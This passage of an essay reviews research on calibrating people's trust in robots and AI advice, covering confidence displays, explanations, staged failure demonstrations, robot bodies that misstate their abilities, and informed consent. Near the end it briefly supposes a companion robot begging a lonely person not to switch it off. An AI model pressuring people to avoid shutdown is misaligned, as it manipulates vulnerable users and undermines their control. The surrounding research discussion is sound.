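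Another approach is to explain how the robot works. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, found in an online study that teaching people technical concepts behind a robot improved their mental models of it. This should help with faults that nobody thought to list. For example, someone who knows that a robot steers by a laser near the floor can work out that a suitcase might block it.

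### Showing the robot's confidence

People may assume that a robot that acts decisively is sure of what it is doing. A confidence display should correct this. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual road at night in front of a driverless car. In some rounds, a screen on the car read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In others, the car had no such screen and braked unevenly to suggest hesitation, more erratically when its confidence was low.

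Participants trusted the car more and felt safer when it had a screen showing its confidence, and when that confidence was high. But the car stopped every time, so it was just as safe at 20% as at 90%, and the number misled anyone who trusted it less at 20%. The car also braked smoothly only when it had the screen. This favoured the screen in the comparison, so the experiment can't show whether the percentage itself helped.

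The percentage was also hard to interpret. Four of the 26 participants thought at some point that it was the car's battery level. Another said that even 95% felt insecure, which is reasonable if it means a one-in-20 chance of being run over. But the display didn't show the chance that the car would stop, which is what a pedestrian needs to know. A car can be unsure whether someone wants to cross and still be certain to stop for them.

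Luo and colleagues compare their results with those of a study of delivery robots by Cumbal and others, in which confidence displays made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Luo and colleagues suggest that people care more about confidence when the danger is greater. The difference in braking could also explain why Luo's results were much stronger.

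Experiments with AI advice have tested decisions more directly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which people accepted an AI's confident recommendations more often than its unconfident ones, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing when to doubt it didn't help them find the right answer. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate. The general sign at the station had a similar effect.

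A confidence display can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI systems' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, and proposes testing whether people do better with reliability figures based on measured performance. For a robot, this could mean showing its past success rate at the job instead of its stated confidence.

### Explaining decisions

An explanation should correct the belief that an instruction is sound just because a robot gave it. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Should I Believe?* by showing 176 online participants a video from the viewpoint of someone whose family healthcare robot says at 4 pm that it is time for their medicine. The person remembers it being due at 5 pm and questions the robot. In one version the robot repeats its information, and in the other it gives a detailed explanation based on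 its records. Participants then said when they would take the medicine and what had probably caused the disagreement.

| Participants' response | Robot disclosed little | Robot disclosed much |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot, among those who chose 4 pm or 5 pm | 73% | 63% |
| Thought the person was mistaken | 50% | 22% |
| Thought someone else had changed the robot's information | 5% | 35% |

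Overall, 68% of those who chose one of the two times followed the robot. The explanation greatly changed what people thought had happened, but its effect on their decisions was not statistically significant. The fuller answer mentioned an iPad and a family sharing account, so people could easily infer that a relative had changed the schedule. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, nor did it matter whether the robot was sociable or curt.

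The explanation may still have affected decisions. The difference between 73% and 63% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. People's choices were also closely related to what they thought had happened. Of those who thought the person was mistaken, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who thought someone else had changed its information. An explanation that moves people from the first belief to the second should therefore reduce reliance on the robot, and a larger study might well detect this.

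The researchers describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust, but that is hard to establish because the video never revealed who was right and a stored schedule is often more accurate than memory. Participants were also defending somebody else's memory. The clearest sign of overtrust is that 16 of the 35 people who thought the robot was at fault still chose its time. They had no good reason to follow it unless they thought an hour made little difference.

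Explanations seem to work better when they help people spot errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning did. It also cites a study in which making a system easier to interpret could increase overconfidence. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that too much transparency can overwhelm users. The healthcare robot might have helped more by saying that someone had changed the schedule and asking the person to check the label on the bottle.

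### Demonstrating failures

People who have only seen a robot succeed may believe it doesn't fail. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes correcting this in structured first sessions, where users learn what the robot can't do before they use it unsupervised. Because the aim is to match expectations to ability, the sessions would also show people who expect too little what the robot does well.

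An ordinary demonstration would often show no failures. A robot that succeeds at 95% of its tasks has about a 60% chance of completing ten in a row without an error. The trainer therefore has to arrange a failure and then tell users how rare failures are. Without that explanation, users may underestimate the robot. For example, the cat owners who first watched their robot fail began with much less trust in it.

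There is little direct evidence that such sessions improve calibration. In the skin-cancer experiment, the bad examples had no more effect than the good ones, but they were predictions in which the software had low confidence, and these are less memorable than watching a robot drop a vase. The sessions would also need to be repeated because, as *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* notes, a robot's software may improve or its parts may wear out while the user's beliefs do not change.

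The station's staff could push a dummy out from behind a suitcase into the delivery robot's path. They would see within a minute that the robot brakes too late, which they might not learn from months of ordinary operation. Passengers would not be at this demonstration, so they would need a signal on the robot itself.

### Signals and honest bodies

Such signals should correct the belief that a robot has noticed someone when it hasn't. In Wang and colleagues' field-of-view experiment, the most precise test of a related remedy, the virtual blocks on the table led to the most accurate judgements. Participants took longer to interpret the blocks but did not find the task much harder. The researchers therefore recommend such markers for work where accuracy matters most.

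The deeper eye sockets helped less, but they may be more useful in public because pedestrians don't wear headsets. The researchers sank Pepper's eyes until the edges of the sockets appeared to limit its view to what the camera covers. A manufacturer could build the same shape into a robot's head. The sockets work without a screen or a warning because people already know that eyes can't see through the face around them.

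Both designs show what a robot could see, not what it has detected, and the Cruise taxi's camera showed how much these can differ. A signal that appears only after the software detects someone would be closer to what a pedestrian needs to know. Luo and colleagues describe a car with one signal for automated driving and another for its intention to give way. If only the automated-driving signal appears, the car may have misjudged the situation.

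A second signal helps only if people know it should appear. A light on the delivery robot would stay off for the boy behind the suitcase, but he might not know this means the robot hasn't detected him. In a crowded station, the light might also come on for the woman next to him, and he could think the robot had detected him. Signals that point at the detected person would avoid this mistake, but a false detection would still mislead people.

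There are simpler ways to make a robot's body show what it can do. The delivery robot's makers could hide the video-call lenses and put a bright band around the laser near the floor. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) notes that people can keep a wrong mental model of a robot even after they have used it, so the body may matter long after the first meeting. But according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, designers increasingly base the look of friendly robots on fiction and anime, a style that conveys warmth and competence but not the robot's limits.

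### A humanlike assistant in a car that crashes

Car makers could put a small humanoid robot on the dashboard to tell passengers what a driverless car is doing. Earlier studies found that such robots made cars seem more competent or trustworthy, but nothing went wrong on the journeys they tested. *“Warning!” Benefits and Pitfalls of Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicle Informational Assistants* (Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens after an accident.

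In three online experiments, 296, 199 and 192 people watched a simulated car journey from inside the car. It ended with the car overtaking a stopped bus and hitting a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it, leaving no time to brake. Some participants heard an assistant speak in either a chatty or a factual style. The assistant was either a voice alone or the humanoid robot Nao, which turned its head towards the passenger to speak. Others heard no speech, with or without Nao on the dashboard. The assistant had no control over the car.

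| Experiment | Before the accident | Effect of Nao on trust afterwards | Effect of Nao on blame for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Assistant keeps looking for chances to overtake | None detected | None detected |
| Second | Assistant says it is not looking to overtake, until the bus stops | Higher on one of three measures | Higher if Nao was silent |
| Third | Car deals safely with four other buses | None detected | None detected |

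The one positive result for trust is weak, because it came from a single question and did not appear in two longer questionnaires. The effect was strongest with the chatty style, where trust was 18 points higher on a 100-point scale with Nao than with the voice alone. Even if the effect is real, it isn't calibration, because a robot that only talks doesn't help the car stop.

In the second experiment, people blamed the car more when Nao sat silently on the dashboard than when it spoke or when there was neither a robot nor a voice. Wallbridge and colleagues suggest that a silent robot looks like a fault that might have contributed to the accident. They also suspect that participants expected Nao to intervene. One participant found it "disconcerting when the AV took its eyes off the road", despite knowing that the eyes did nothing.

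In the third experiment, trust rose with each safe encounter and then fell sharply after the accident. Among people who heard the chatty assistant, it fell 13 points further with Nao than with the voice alone. The safe encounters had raised passengers' expectations, but passengers had not learned about the one situation the car handled badly. The assistant told them it was safe to overtake, when it could have told them that the bus hid part of the road. Wallbridge and colleagues did not try such a warning, which would have been a better test of whether an assistant can calibrate trust.

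### Can information make consent informed?

These remedies mostly assume that people with better information will make better decisions. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that information alone can't secure informed consent to social robots. Informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to decide freely. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" hasn't given informed consent if they don't realise they will lose a whole organ.

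Berzuk and colleagues think social robots undermine both requirements. A robot's smile or gaze suggests feelings and attention the robot doesn't have, and people may respond to these cues even when they know better, just as they grow attached to film characters they know are fictional. A robot can also put social pressure on people, who may see it as objective because it is a computer. So even someone who understands the robot perfectly may not decide freely.

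Berzuk and colleagues' argument also applies to robots that seem to have abilities they lack. The philosopher John Danaher considers it worse for a robot to hide an ability, for example by looking away while a concealed camera keeps watching. On this view, false eyes would at most make people too cautious. Berzuk and colleagues object that a false appearance of ability can also lead to overtrust. The delivery robot example supports their objection, since the robot's lenses persuade the boy that it is safe to step out.

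The evidence that people can't resist a robot's influence is less convincing. Berzuk and colleagues cite the tedious-task experiment, but only about half of its participants kept obeying the robot. Studies in which robots influence people can show that information is useless only if some participants received good information and it made no difference.

One reply to Berzuk and colleagues is that disclosure still helps if it is timely and specific to the task. They partly accept this, since they recommend making a robot's deceptive nature as transparent as possible. The blocks that marked Pepper's field of view appeared where and when people needed them, and nearly eliminated the errors. By contrast, the drone operators who changed their answers in response to random advice had heard only a general warning that the robot could make mistakes.

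Timely, relevant explanations aren't always enough. The healthcare robot's explanation came as people were deciding and concerned the medicine in question, yet most still followed the robot. Unlike the blocks, the explanation gave them no way to tell who was right. The reply also addresses only people's understanding of what a robot can do. Knowing how far a companion robot can see won't help a lonely person refuse when it begs not to be switched off.

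Bystanders like the boy never get the chance to consent. For cases where people can't protect themselves, Berzuk and colleagues draw on the law that requires bars to take steps to protect drunk customers, because the business profits from the risk it creates. By the same reasoning, the delivery company would have to remove the robot's false eyes or add a sensor that can see over a suitcase. Printing a warning on the robot would not be enough.
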